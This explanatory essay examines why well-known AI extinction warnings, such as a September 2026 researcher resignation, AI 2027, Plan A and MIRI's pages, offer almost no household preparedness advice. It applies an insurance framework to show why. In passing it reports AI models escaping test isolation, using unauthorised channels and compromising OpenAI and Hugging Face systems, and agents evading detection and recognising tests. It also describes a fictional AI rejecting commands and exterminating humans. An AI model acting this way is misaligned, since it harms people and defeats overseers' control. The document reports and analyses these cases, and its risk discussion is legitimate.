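# Why AI doom forecasts rarely come with concrete advice for individuals to prepare

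## What the warnings predict and what readers ask

A doom forecast is a public statement that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has a substantial chance of causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. AI researchers have made such forecasts for years. Most include a proposal for governments or the AI industry, but few include anything that would protect a household. In September 2026, one of these forecasts reached a mass audience and drew complaints about the missing advice.

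### The September 2026 warning

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. The company's founders left OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to start it in 2021, and Huamani (2026) noted that it has long pitched itself as more safety-minded than the other leading AI developers. Coxon had spent three years at the two companies working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from a very large body of data. He wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He expected systems that could "hack anything, revolutionize any field overnight, and acquire real power and resources". In his view, many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to get there first.

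Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, replied within a day that Coxon was correct, and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making a superintelligent system safe and was "not clearly on track to". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported both statements, along with one from Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, who wrote that more senior employees are more concerned.

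Coxon reported a belief that AI "could" kill everyone by about 2030 but gave no probability in that sentence, while Hubinger gave one for a period running to 2036. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate, not a company forecast. Plenty of serious researchers put the odds far lower, some at effectively zero. Neither man was describing the chatbots people now use, and Hubinger rated the danger from today's public models as low.

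The post had more than 70 million views by the following evening. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared its reach with that of two earlier resignations over safety: Jan Leike's from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew roughly one million. He attributed much of the difference to timing, since Coxon's post appeared during a public backlash against data centres. He also raised the possibility of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep encountering it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience is not evidence for or against the warning.

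In his thread, quoted most fully in CTech's *Gambling with our lives*, Coxon was hopeful about "pacing agreements" between American AI companies, meaning agreements on how fast to develop the technology. He doubted that these would prevent a global race, and thought that stopping one might take "costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he wanted Anthropic and OpenAI to coordinate limits on AI that improves itself first, and thought wider international agreements might follow. He closed with an appeal to fellow researchers, asking whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

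None of this was much use to readers outside the industry. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, a commentary for Fortune, Emily Forlini (2026) described a message from a friend, an arts and culture reporter in local news, who wanted her thoughts on "the impending AI apocalypse and what to do about it". Forlini covers AI but had no advice to give. She wrote that Coxon "doesn't say" what to do, and that his main call to action was for people who work in AI laboratories. By then his post had passed 150 million views and he had gone on a media tour, which suggested to her that he wanted the general public to listen.

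Forlini complained that Coxon supplied no evidence anyone could act on, such as internal emails, a dangerous project that a regulator could shut down, or the names of leaders who should resign. She also complained that he left her friend, the arts reporter, without an answer. Leaked emails would have helped a regulator but would not have given her friend that answer. Forlini also wrote that he suggested no new legislation, which is a little harsh. He had no bill to offer, but a temporary ban on improving models is a drastic policy. Her complaint is strongest where it concerns private individuals. She still saw some value in the post, and credited him with giving up his Anthropic shares and making it easier for other insiders to speak.

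### Why some researchers expect extinction

*Superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Nobody has built it yet. A *timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level, and "by the end of the decade" is a short one. *Alignment* is the work of making an AI system behave as people want. *Misalignment* is the failure of that work, when a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

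The extinction argument starts from how developers make AI systems. They train a model instead of writing out its behaviour line by line. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Marks, who says developers have no reliable way to align the result, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". A model may therefore come out of training with aims slightly different from those intended. While the model is weaker than its developers, they can notice this and retrain it.

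Hubinger mainly worries that they will have only a short time to do so. His concern is *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves its own capabilities, the improved system does the same, and the process becomes too fast for human developers to follow. Amrith Ramkumar, the Wall Street Journal reporter who interviewed Coxon, sketched the remaining steps in PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). In his account, models learn to reject human commands, gain control of things such as drone swarms or robots, and pursue goals that don't require humans. People die because they are in the way or because the system has no reason to keep them alive, so the system need not be malicious.

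In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of OpenAI's infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), on the broadcaster Megyn Kelly's website, OpenAI stressed that the models were running with reduced safeguards. The incident is good evidence for the early part of the argument, that capable systems do things nobody asked for and that their makers can be slow to stop them. It is much weaker evidence for the later part, about runaway self-improvement and the death of everyone.

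Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, disputes that later part. He expects what he calls lossy self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research but human bottlenecks, limited resources and the models' uneven abilities cancel much of the gain. He reads the Hugging Face attack as a case of agents trying to complete their assigned task by means nobody knew they had. A commenter under his post found this only slightly reassuring, since any widely used system will eventually receive a badly specified or malicious instruction. The two also seem to disagree about how fast capabilities will grow, which the commenter guessed was the real disagreement.

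The probabilities attached to the argument also call for caution. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly severe. The figure rose to 10% when respondents were asked specifically about this happening through humans losing control of advanced AI. It is odd that the narrower question got the higher figure, since loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe. Answers that change this much with the wording are rough expressions of worry, but they do show that the worry was common in the field well before Coxon's post.

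### Three outcomes that "doom" runs together

People in the field ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability they give to an AI catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how the September posts brought that question to millions of people outside the field. "The word doom is kind of silly," Coxon told Axios for *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. The word also covers at least three different futures, which is a bigger problem.

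*Extinction* means that everyone dies. Hubinger said explicitly that he meant this, and Lambert gave him credit for being clear, though Lambert thinks the probability is too low to be worth discussing.

A *survivable disaster* is a severe AI-related event that most people live through, such as a pandemic started with an AI system's help or a long failure of the power grid after a cyberattack. Lambert thinks such disasters are well worth debating. So someone who rules out extinction can still have reason to ask what to do if the electricity goes off for a month.

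*Economic upheaval* means that AI destroys jobs, or changes what work is worth, faster than people can adjust. Some doom figures include it, even though it need not kill anyone directly. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in September 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of catastrophic consequences from advanced AI at 25%, and that he counted loss of human control, dangerous misuse and severe job disruption among those consequences. His 25% and Hubinger's 10% may therefore not be estimates of the same event, since part of the 25% could consist of futures in which people are alive but out of work.

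Some forecasts deliberately cover both extinction and outcomes that people would survive. Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", which could include a world where humans survive but have permanently lost control of their future. That would be bad enough to count as doom, but the survivors would still have lives to plan.

The distinction matters for advice because "How should I prepare?" means something different in each case. Someone worried about a grid failure is asking about water, food and medicine. Someone worried about upheaval in the job market is asking about savings and skills, and the answer depends heavily on the timeline. A person who expects the change in 2028 has little time to retrain, while one who expects it in 2045 has most of a career. A large part of the dispute is over whether individuals can prepare for extinction at all.

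### Four kinds of answer

When people do reply to "what should I do?", their answers differ in who has to act and in who benefits.

| Kind of answer | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Protective advice | Steps that make a person or household safer if a disaster happens | Storing drinking water |
| Life-planning advice | Guidance on savings, work, children or where to live, given expected changes from AI | Building up savings because one's occupation may shrink |
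| Contribution advice | Steps by which an individual helps prevent the disaster for everyone | Telephoning a legislator |
| Collective remedy | A measure that only governments, companies or states acting together can take | A law banning superintelligence |

The last example is a real proposal. Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes an agency that would monitor the most advanced systems for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. The bill is a collective remedy, which no household can carry out. A voter who calls a senator's office to support it is following contribution advice. Commentators often confuse the two, which can make a warning look more practical for individuals than it is.

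Almost everything proposed in September 2026 belonged to the bottom half of the table. Coxon's pacing agreements and temporary ban are collective remedies, and his appeal to researchers is contribution advice for the small number of people who work at the laboratories. Forlini found that social media users widened that advice a little by urging everyone to call their legislators. Politicians also proposed collective remedies. According to Lichtenberg, within about 48 hours of the post a former British Treasury minister had called for a multinational treaty on superintelligence and a Labour MP had proposed a ban on "out-of-control" model development. Even Hopkins (2026), whose personal newsletter *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* has a section headed "What You Do", began that section with "Not much, alone" and then asked readers to pay attention to the companies and to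 Washington.

Protective advice came up at least once, but only to be rejected. CBS News interviewed Coxon for *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026). In the title of the accompanying video, he says that prepping, or privately stockpiling supplies and building skills for a disaster, won't help in an AI takeover.

### Five explanations of the gap

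One explanation, which draws on Coxon's reported answer to CBS, is that no private measure would work against extinction, so an honest forecaster has none to recommend. Another is that private advice would do harm even if it helped a little, because it would draw money and attention away from preventing the disaster. People who take survivable disasters more seriously reply that useful preparation exists and that forecasters have neglected it. The warnings may also have been written for researchers and officials with some power over the outcome, then reached the public without being adapted. Sceptics hold that the lack of advice counts against the warnings, since people who truly expected a catastrophe within a few years would be preparing for it and telling others how.

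## What the best-known warnings tell people to do

All five explanations assume that the advice is missing. But Forlini was complaining about one post by one researcher, and the best-known warnings about AI are mostly longer and often include recommendations. They contain pages of suggestions for readers who want to help prevent a catastrophe, but almost nothing for those who want to protect their families. The gap is therefore real, though narrower than Forlini's complaint suggests.

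### Proposals for governments

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning. It called for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" and to rank that risk with dangers like nuclear war and pandemics. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, along with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its brevity allowed people who disagreed about most of AI policy to sign it, but also meant that it called for collective action without specifying what should be done or who should do it.

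Three years later, people in the industry asked for something more definite. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes a July 2026 letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including some chief executives and chief scientists. They wanted the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a slowdown itself, and only a government could grant their request.

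*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a much longer and more specific warning. Its five authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI partly because he lost confidence that it would behave responsibly, and the blogger Scott Alexander. Vice President JD Vance read the report, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). It tells the story of the next few years of AI development one period at a time, with two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race". In the race ending, humanity loses control of its future in 2027 and is extinct by 2030.

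*AI 2027* states that its scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy, so it has no advice for anyone, including governments. The race ending mentions people in bunkers, but they die too. It seems unfair to fault the authors for this, since they set out to make a forecast and published their recommendations separately.

Their recommendations for governments came in July 2026 with *AI 2040: Plan A*, another scenario from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that Kokotajlo leads. This time they say they are primarily recommending a course of action. They think AI companies will probably build smarter-than-human systems within one to ten years, and that the companies' lack of any adequate plan for controlling these systems "could easily get us all killed". Even if the companies aligned their systems, they argue, a handful of people, or possibly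 just one, would control the world's only superintelligences. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing. The two countries delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander, who contributed some of the writing but is not listed as an author, explains how the agreement would work. Neither country would trust the other, so the deal has to hold even if both try to cheat. The two governments would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because only a few companies design them and few factories make them. They would then trace existing chips through customer records and move them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors could inspect the other's work. The AI Futures Project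 estimates that this would account for 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. AI would advance to roughly the level of the most gifted humans by the mid-2030s and then pause while those systems worked on alignment inside secured data centres.

All of this is a purely collective remedy, which no household could carry out itself. Alexander adds one fairly light piece of contribution advice. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, readers can ask whether that politician's vision of the future is as good as Plan A and, if it isn't, "consider demanding that they do better". The project's next step was for specialists. The day after publication, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, listed open research questions and invited people to apply for jobs.

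Kokotajlo took a shorter set of proposals to Congress on 30 September 2026. He testified before the Senate subcommittee responsible for disaster management, a natural place to discuss household preparation. The hearing's full subject was "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave about a 50% chance that AI companies will have automated their own research by the end of 2028. Once that happens, he argued, people will depend on AI-written explanations to understand what the AI is doing. They may also lose their ability to check it, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

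The witness made two recommendations. The first was much greater transparency. OpenAI had let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate only one of that summer's incidents and had given it six days on the premises. He compared this to inspecting Jurassic Park after one death without being able to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research, which by recent estimates uses around half of all computing at OpenAI and Anthropic. He suggested 10% as an example of a better share. Although the hearing was about disasters, in his five minutes he didn't mention what the public should do in one, or discuss emergency supplies, public warnings or the other usual business of disaster management. His choice was reasonable, because senators can compel a company to disclose things but can do little about what people store at home.

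### Appeals to people inside the laboratories

Coxon ended his September post with an appeal to other researchers. Bengio (2026) made a blunter one in his letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Hinton, and many of the people now building advanced AI learned from him or his work. He addressed the letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work".

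Most of the letter is about motivated reasoning, including his own. He writes that he played down the arguments of worried colleagues for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, until ChatGPT made this impossible. He concedes that staff have real reasons to stay, above all their access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing the race enough, and that governments are not on course to regulate in time. He proposes that staff instead join organisations such as LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design, which he says lacks time "and people like you".

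This is the most demanding form of contribution advice, since it asks people to give up some of the best jobs in the world. It is also about as concrete as advice can be, but very few people can follow it.

On 23 September, Yoshua Bengio told governments that AI agents had acted against instructions and tried to avoid detection, and that the companies building them had no convincing technical solution (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). A week earlier he gave an interview to the news agency AFP. The summary in The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) lists his remedies as institutions, treaties and democratic safeguards, with guardrails similar to those on nuclear arms. Newspaper readers thus got much the same remedies as the Security Council, although they cannot negotiate treaties.

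### Advice for the general reader

The AI Futures Project's *What you can do about AI 2027* gives the most detailed answer to "what should I do?" It begins with the race ending and promises "the best ways for you to improve humanity's chances". The project writes with some alarm because it thought humanity might have only two years before its fate was sealed. It also asks readers not to take extreme uncooperative actions or do things that seem very bad by ordinary ethical standards.

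Much of the page is about governments and companies rather than individuals. Under the heading "Preparing for the intelligence explosion", meaning the kind of runaway self-improvement Hubinger worries about, it describes a world that would be ready for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. In that world, governments have put tens of billions into preparedness and regularly interview leading researchers. AI companies publish safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a system will not cause catastrophic harm, and hold back any system whose case is weak. Every instruction that a chief executive or president gives to an AGI is logged and monitored to prevent a coup. The United States and China use inspectors and checks built into the chips to enforce an agreement. The page leaves detailed recommendations for governments and companies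 to a later project.

The advice for individuals starts with learning through podcasts, essays on how AI might take over or help a small group seize power, and a course on alignment or AI governance, preferably with a friend. A footnote lists about a dozen more readings.

Jobs come next and take up the most space. The page describes six kinds of work:

- research and advocacy on AI policy, along with forecasting;
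- technical research on alignment and on testing what AI systems can do;
- building AI applications that help people make decisions or coordinate;
- journalism and other communication;
- information security, to stop thieves from taking the most powerful models;
- operations and management at AI safety organisations.

The page names fellowships or employers for the policy work, the technical research and the journalism, but not for the other three, and it refers readers to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, for more jobs. Forlini's friend, the arts reporter, could apply for the Tarbell fellowship, which the page recommends to people who want to enter AI journalism. That would give the friend a way to cover the apocalypse, but the friend had asked what to do about it.

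The last part is for people who don't want to change jobs, or who want to do more outside their job. They can contribute to public discussion on blogs, podcasts and social media, talk openly to friends and family, or start an AI safety club at their college. They can also donate, and the authors list their own organisation as one possible recipient. Anyone thinking of giving more than $200,000 can email the authors for advice.

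The authors also suggest that people who cannot help yet consider "preparing to contribute" in case AGI arrives after 2027. They write that timelines are uncertain and that their own median forecasts at the time ranged from 2028 to 2032. This suggestion is the closest the page comes to life-planning advice, since it invites people to arrange their next few years around a timeline. But the advice is about preparing to help, and the authors do not discuss how a person might cope.

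In the comments, two readers suggested additions to the page's advice on how to contribute. One, a volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, thought the list should include activism. While keeping an unrelated day job, this person had lobbied state and federal officials, organised a protest and run a local chapter, and a congressional representative's office had confirmed that the repeated calls and emails made a difference. The other reader recommended learning formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a program does what it should.

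Every suggestion on the page works by changing what happens to everyone. Suppose one person reads all the essays, moves into AI policy and gives away a tenth of their salary, while their neighbour does nothing. Both benefit equally if those efforts help to prevent a disaster, and both are equally exposed if a misaligned superintelligence, a pandemic or a month without electricity comes anyway. The page suggests no step that would leave the person who takes it better off in a disaster that the rest of the world failed to prevent. It has no list of supplies to store, no savings target, no advice on where to live, no list of warning signs and no plan for when things go wrong.

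The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations concerned with superintelligence, has a similar page, *Take Action*, from around October 2024. Its central proposal is an international "off-switch", meaning the agreements, policies and physical infrastructure needed to shut down dangerous AI projects. Individuals have a role because politicians respond to constituents. MIRI writes that, for many readers, the main thing to do is to start conversations about the risk and understand it better.

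MIRI gives more guidance on how to have these conversations than the AI Futures Project does. It tells readers to be honest, not to assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem, to avoid turning AI into a partisan issue, and to aim for a broad coalition over a small, passionate one. It also suggests reaching many people at once, since an hour on a podcast with hundreds of listeners may be better spent than an hour with one friend. This is slightly at odds with the encouragement to talk to co-workers, because few people have a podcast. MIRI concedes that raising awareness "can't save the world on its own".

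The rest of the page lists 19 organisations, many of them marked as hiring or accepting donations, and loosely ranks careers. MIRI thinks the odds of aligning a superintelligence are very low, so it puts policy work first and considers alignment research more important in the long run than the short run. It also includes human enhancement and whole-brain emulation, the copying of a human mind into a computer, as long shots that might produce better alignment researchers. The page has no advice on protecting a household.

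In the closing chapters of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book for a mass audience, MIRI leaders Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence and ask ordinary readers to press their elected representatives for one. On the book's website, Soares explains in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* why they will not lead with less alarming risks, such as job losses or AI-assisted bioterrorism. He thinks people notice when a speaker is hiding a larger worry. He also thinks the tactic is unnecessary. At one dinner where guests raised the danger of terrorists using AI, an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI wiping everyone out, possibly within three years.

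Soares's other objection is more relevant to household advice. He argues that measures against bioterrorism do little to prevent superintelligence from being built, so a public that hears only about bioterrorism will demand the wrong laws. That is a sound reason to talk about extinction if the goal is a ban, but it also leads the book away from survivable disasters, in which stored food or medicine might help. The endorsements on the same page also focus on government action. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who doubts that AI is heading towards human extinction, still praises the book's proposals for "global guardrails".

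### The documents side by side

The table lists each document's main recommendations. *Plan A* has more than a dozen supplements, so its row is considerably simplified.

| Document | Addressee | Main recommendations | Kind of answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety, extinction statement, May 2023 | The world in general | Make the risk of extinction a global priority | Collective remedy, unspecified |
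| Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Anyone interested in where AI is heading | None, by design | None |
| AI Futures Project, *What you can do about AI 2027* | Individuals with time, skills or money to give | Learning, jobs, public discussion, talking to friends, donating; a sketch of better policy | Contribution advice, with some collective remedies |
| MIRI, *Take Action*, about October 2024 | The general public | An international off-switch; conversations, donations, careers | Collective remedy and contribution advice |
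| Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its website, 2025 | General readers and officials | An international halt; pressure on representatives; open talk of extinction | Collective remedy and contribution advice |
| AI Futures Project, *AI 2040: Plan A*, July 2026 | Governments, chiefly the US and China | An international deal, audited data centres, public research | Collective remedy |
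| Kokotajlo, spoken Senate testimony, 30 September 2026 | US senators | Transparency; less computing power for automating AI research | Collective remedy |
| Bengio, open letter, 8 October 2026 | Researchers at the leading AI companies | Leave, and work on safer AI elsewhere | Contribution advice |

Contribution advice appears in four of the eight rows, which cover every document that gives advice to individuals. Six rows contain a collective remedy. No row contains protective advice, and life-planning advice is limited to the remark about preparing to contribute later.

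Two proposals touch on household finances. *Plan A* includes a "citizen's dividend" to support people whose work AI has taken over. As Alexander describes it, the payment starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for an extreme fall in prices. Kokotajlo told the senators that taking computing power away from AI research would, among other things, lower prices for consumers. Both would be welcome, but a family can do nothing except vote to bring them about. The AI Futures Project published a dozen posts on its blog between December 2025 and early October 2026, on subjects ranging from timelines to Chinese chip-making equipment, and none is titled as guidance for households.

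We chose these eight documents for their prominence, and a random sample might look different. They are also less varied than their number suggests, since Kokotajlo and his colleagues produced four, people at MIRI produced two, and Bengio, who wrote the letter, also signed the 2023 statement. Choosing famous warnings probably skews the result too, because a proposed treaty attracts more attention from senators and reporters than a list of food to store. Personal guides to preparing for AI do exist, and a sample that included them would contain some protective advice. The table is therefore weak evidence of how often such advice appears in all writing about AI risk, but it does show what people are likely to find if they hear that AI may kill everyone and look up the best-known sources.

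## The view that no private measure would work against extinction

The simplest explanation for the missing advice is that there is none to give. Coxon seemed to hold this view when he told CBS that prepping won't help in an AI takeover. If everyone will die however they prepare, a forecaster who recommends storing water is offering false comfort, and an honest one will talk about treaties instead. This argument is convincing for extinction but much less so as an explanation for the general lack of advice, because many of the outcomes forecasters fear would leave most people alive.

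### Why there might be no refuge

Most shelters work because nothing is searching for the people inside. Floodwater stays below high ground, radioactive fallout decays, and an epidemic runs out of people to infect. An AI system whose goals required removing humans could find the shelters and adapt to their defences. If it were far more capable than all of humanity, it would be better at finding people than they are at hiding.

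The race ending of *AI 2027* describes an extinction in which private preparation fails. By 2030 a single AI called Consensus-1 controls most of the economy, and it spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. When the remaining humans become an impediment, it releases a dozen "quiet-spreading biological weapons" in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as "preppers in bunkers" and "sailors on submarines".

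A missile submarine is one of the best hiding places anyone has built, and it carries months of food and makes its own oxygen. If its crew cannot hide from the AI in the story, a family with a cellar full of tinned food certainly can't. The family would also have no warning. In the years before the attack, the AI helps to cure most diseases and end poverty, and people trust it more as time passes without trouble, so nobody has a reason to be in the cellar when the attack comes.

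An AI could also cause extinction without hunting anyone. If it kept covering farmland with factories, people who had stored two years of food would emerge from shelter unable to grow more. Stored supplies help people survive disasters that end before the supplies run out.

All of this is fiction, so it cannot show that a real AI would be so thorough. It does mention people who prepare privately, but only to dismiss them in a parenthesis.

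David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who also runs the AI-risk nonprofit Evitable, wrote, "All other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct" (Krueger, 2026). He was responding in January 2026 to a survey on how individuals and societies could become resilient as AI changes their lives, and which coping strategies to teach. He said the questions seemed to assume humans would go on existing. He thought extinction could be more likely than not, either through a sudden event like the one in *AI 2027* or through a gradual loss of human control. His main recommendation was an international ban on developing more powerful AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, likewise holds that avoiding extinction would take coordination among "all relevant companies and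 governments".

Krueger's sentence is hard to dispute, but it applies only to futures where everyone dies. Resilience is worthless in those futures but may be worth a lot in the others, which could have a probability of nearly half even on his estimate.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, objected in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today. He argued that a world able to cure ageing by 2029 should also have filtered air, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and sensors that quickly detect unknown viruses. By his rough figures, better air would cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of four, immediate quarantine by a factor of three and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. The combined factor of 18 would be enough to stop even measles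 from spreading. He still expected a war with such an AI to be extremely dangerous, but thought that a high chance of the attack partly failing might deter the AI from trying.

Buterin also suggested giving individuals an AI on their own devices that is loyal to them. Replying under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a repost on the forum LessWrong, Kokotajlo pointed out that humanity never works out how to make such an AI in the race ending.

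Buterin's case is reasonable, but it leaves a household with little to do. He thinks a refuge is possible but accepts that saving more than "a small community of hobbyists" would take collective measures, which he expects cities and governments to provide for the most part. These would work only if local authorities ran their own security, the AI could not hack every defence at once, and it had not persuaded people that defending themselves was pointless. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, also doubts that an AI could easily kill everyone, as he explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* If he is right, there would be survivors, but they might be people on remote islands rather than those who had stored the most supplies.

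### Self-insurance and self-protection

A 1972 economics paper by Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker, *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguishes two things people can do about a possible loss besides buying insurance. *Self-insurance* makes the loss smaller if it happens, as when a farmer stores water in case of drought. *Self-protection* makes the loss less likely, as a burglar alarm does. The blog Healthcare Economist writes the probability of loss under self-protection as $p(e)$, where $e$ is the effort a person makes. The probability falls as effort rises, while the size of the loss stays the same.

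Most people face several possible disasters at once, so the benefit of a precaution is a sum over scenarios:

$$B=\sum_i \left(p_i L_i - p_i' L_i'\right)$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability of scenario $i$, and $L_i$ is the person's loss if it occurs. Primes mark their values after the person takes the precaution. Pure self-insurance lowers some of the $L_i$ without changing any $p_i$, and pure self-protection does the reverse. The precaution is worth taking if $B$ exceeds its cost. Ehrlich and Becker's theory also allows for people's attitudes to risk, which this sum leaves out.

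The most important loss here is one's own life, but their theory deals with goods that have a market value. Cook and Graham noted in the 1970s that it left out irreplaceable things, for which the market offers no perfect substitute. One way around this is to measure losses as a chance of dying instead of in money, so that $L_i$ is the probability that the person dies if scenario $i$ happens.

Insurance is useless against extinction because nobody would be left to pay or receive a claim. Self-insurance requires lowering $L$, and if there is no refuge, $L$ is 1 with or without a bunker. Self-protection is possible in principle, since the probability of extinction, $p$, depends on what companies and governments do, but one household's effort changes it by an amount too small to notice. *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) applies both ideas to whole countries, which are large enough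 to make a visible difference to $p$. In these terms, a treaty on superintelligence is self-protection by states, and individuals who follow contribution advice add a very small amount to it.

The numbers in this table are invented, and serve only to show how the sum works.

| Scenario | Probability | Chance of dying in it without a kit | Chance of dying in it with a kit | Benefit of the kit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
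| Survivable disaster | 5% | 10% | 8% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Extinction | 10% | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The emergency kit cuts the risk of death in the survivable disaster from 10% to 8%. Since the disaster has a 5% chance of happening, the kit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of saving its owner's life. Extinction is twice as likely as the survivable disaster, but it adds nothing to the kit's benefit because the kit wouldn't change the outcome. It may even reduce the benefit slightly, since a person saved by the kit could die in the extinction later.

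Suppose a phone call to a legislator lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion. The caller personally gains only a millionth of the benefit of the kit, so a purely selfish person would buy the kit and not make the call. But about eight billion people each get the same reduction in risk, so the call saves eight lives in expectation, while a kit for a family of four saves 0.004. By this count, the call does two thousand times as much good.

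One in a billion is an invented number too, and nobody knows whether a telephone call has an effect close to that size, or even whether it reliably helps. But the call's effect would have to be below about one in two trillion for the family's kit to be worth more. A forecaster who cares about everyone therefore has a good reason to put the call first. This explains what the well-known warnings emphasize better than it explains what they omit, because the kit still has some value and takes only a sentence to mention.

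Even a small increase in the table's zero would matter. If a bunker gave its owner a 1% chance of permanently surviving an AI takeover, its benefit at a 10% extinction risk would be 1 in 1,000, the same as the kit's in the other scenario. Anyone who calls private measures worthless against extinction has to think the chance is far below 1%. *AI 2027* evidently assumes this, since drones go after the survivors in its scenario.

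### Advice about nuclear war and COVID-19

If forecasters leave out advice only when it would be useless, they should give it for hazards that people can escape. Two recent cases can test this because they involve some of the people who wrote prominent warnings about AI.

Samotsvety is a forecasting group with a strong record in prediction competitions. In March 2022, about two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Samotsvety (2022) tried to work out whether people should leave major cities. Eli Lifland, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, was one of the eight forecasters. They concentrated on London because it seemed a likely target, and because many people in effective altruism live there. This is a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, and it overlaps heavily with the groups that worry about AI. The simplest version of their model multiplies four numbers:

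- a 0.067% chance of a nuclear exchange between Russia and NATO in the next month;
- an 18% chance that London would then be hit;
- a 25% chance that a well-informed person would fail to get out in time;
- a 78% chance that a person still in the city would die.

The resulting risk of death was about 24 in a million, or 24 *micromorts* (one-in-a-million chances of death). For someone with 50 years left to live, that is an average loss of about ten hours of life. The group thought the lost work and hassle of leaving would outweigh this, so it did not recommend leaving.

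In October, Samotsvety put the chance of a nuclear strike on London at about 0.02% for the next one to three months, up from about 0.01% a month in March. It guessed that readers would lose between 2 and 300 hours of life by staying. It gave them a template for entering their own probabilities, along with specific advice to leave if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine.

The advice was definite, but it depended on uncertain numbers. In *Nuclear expert comment on Samotsvety nuclear risk forecast*, Scoblic (2022) called the reasoning questionable and gave his own heavily hedged estimates: a 5% chance of the exchange and a 65% chance of a strike on London if it happened. With the group's other two numbers unchanged, a Londoner who stayed would have lost nearly four months of expected life, and the right advice would have been to leave. So these forecasters gave personal advice even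 though plausibly different assumptions would have reversed it.

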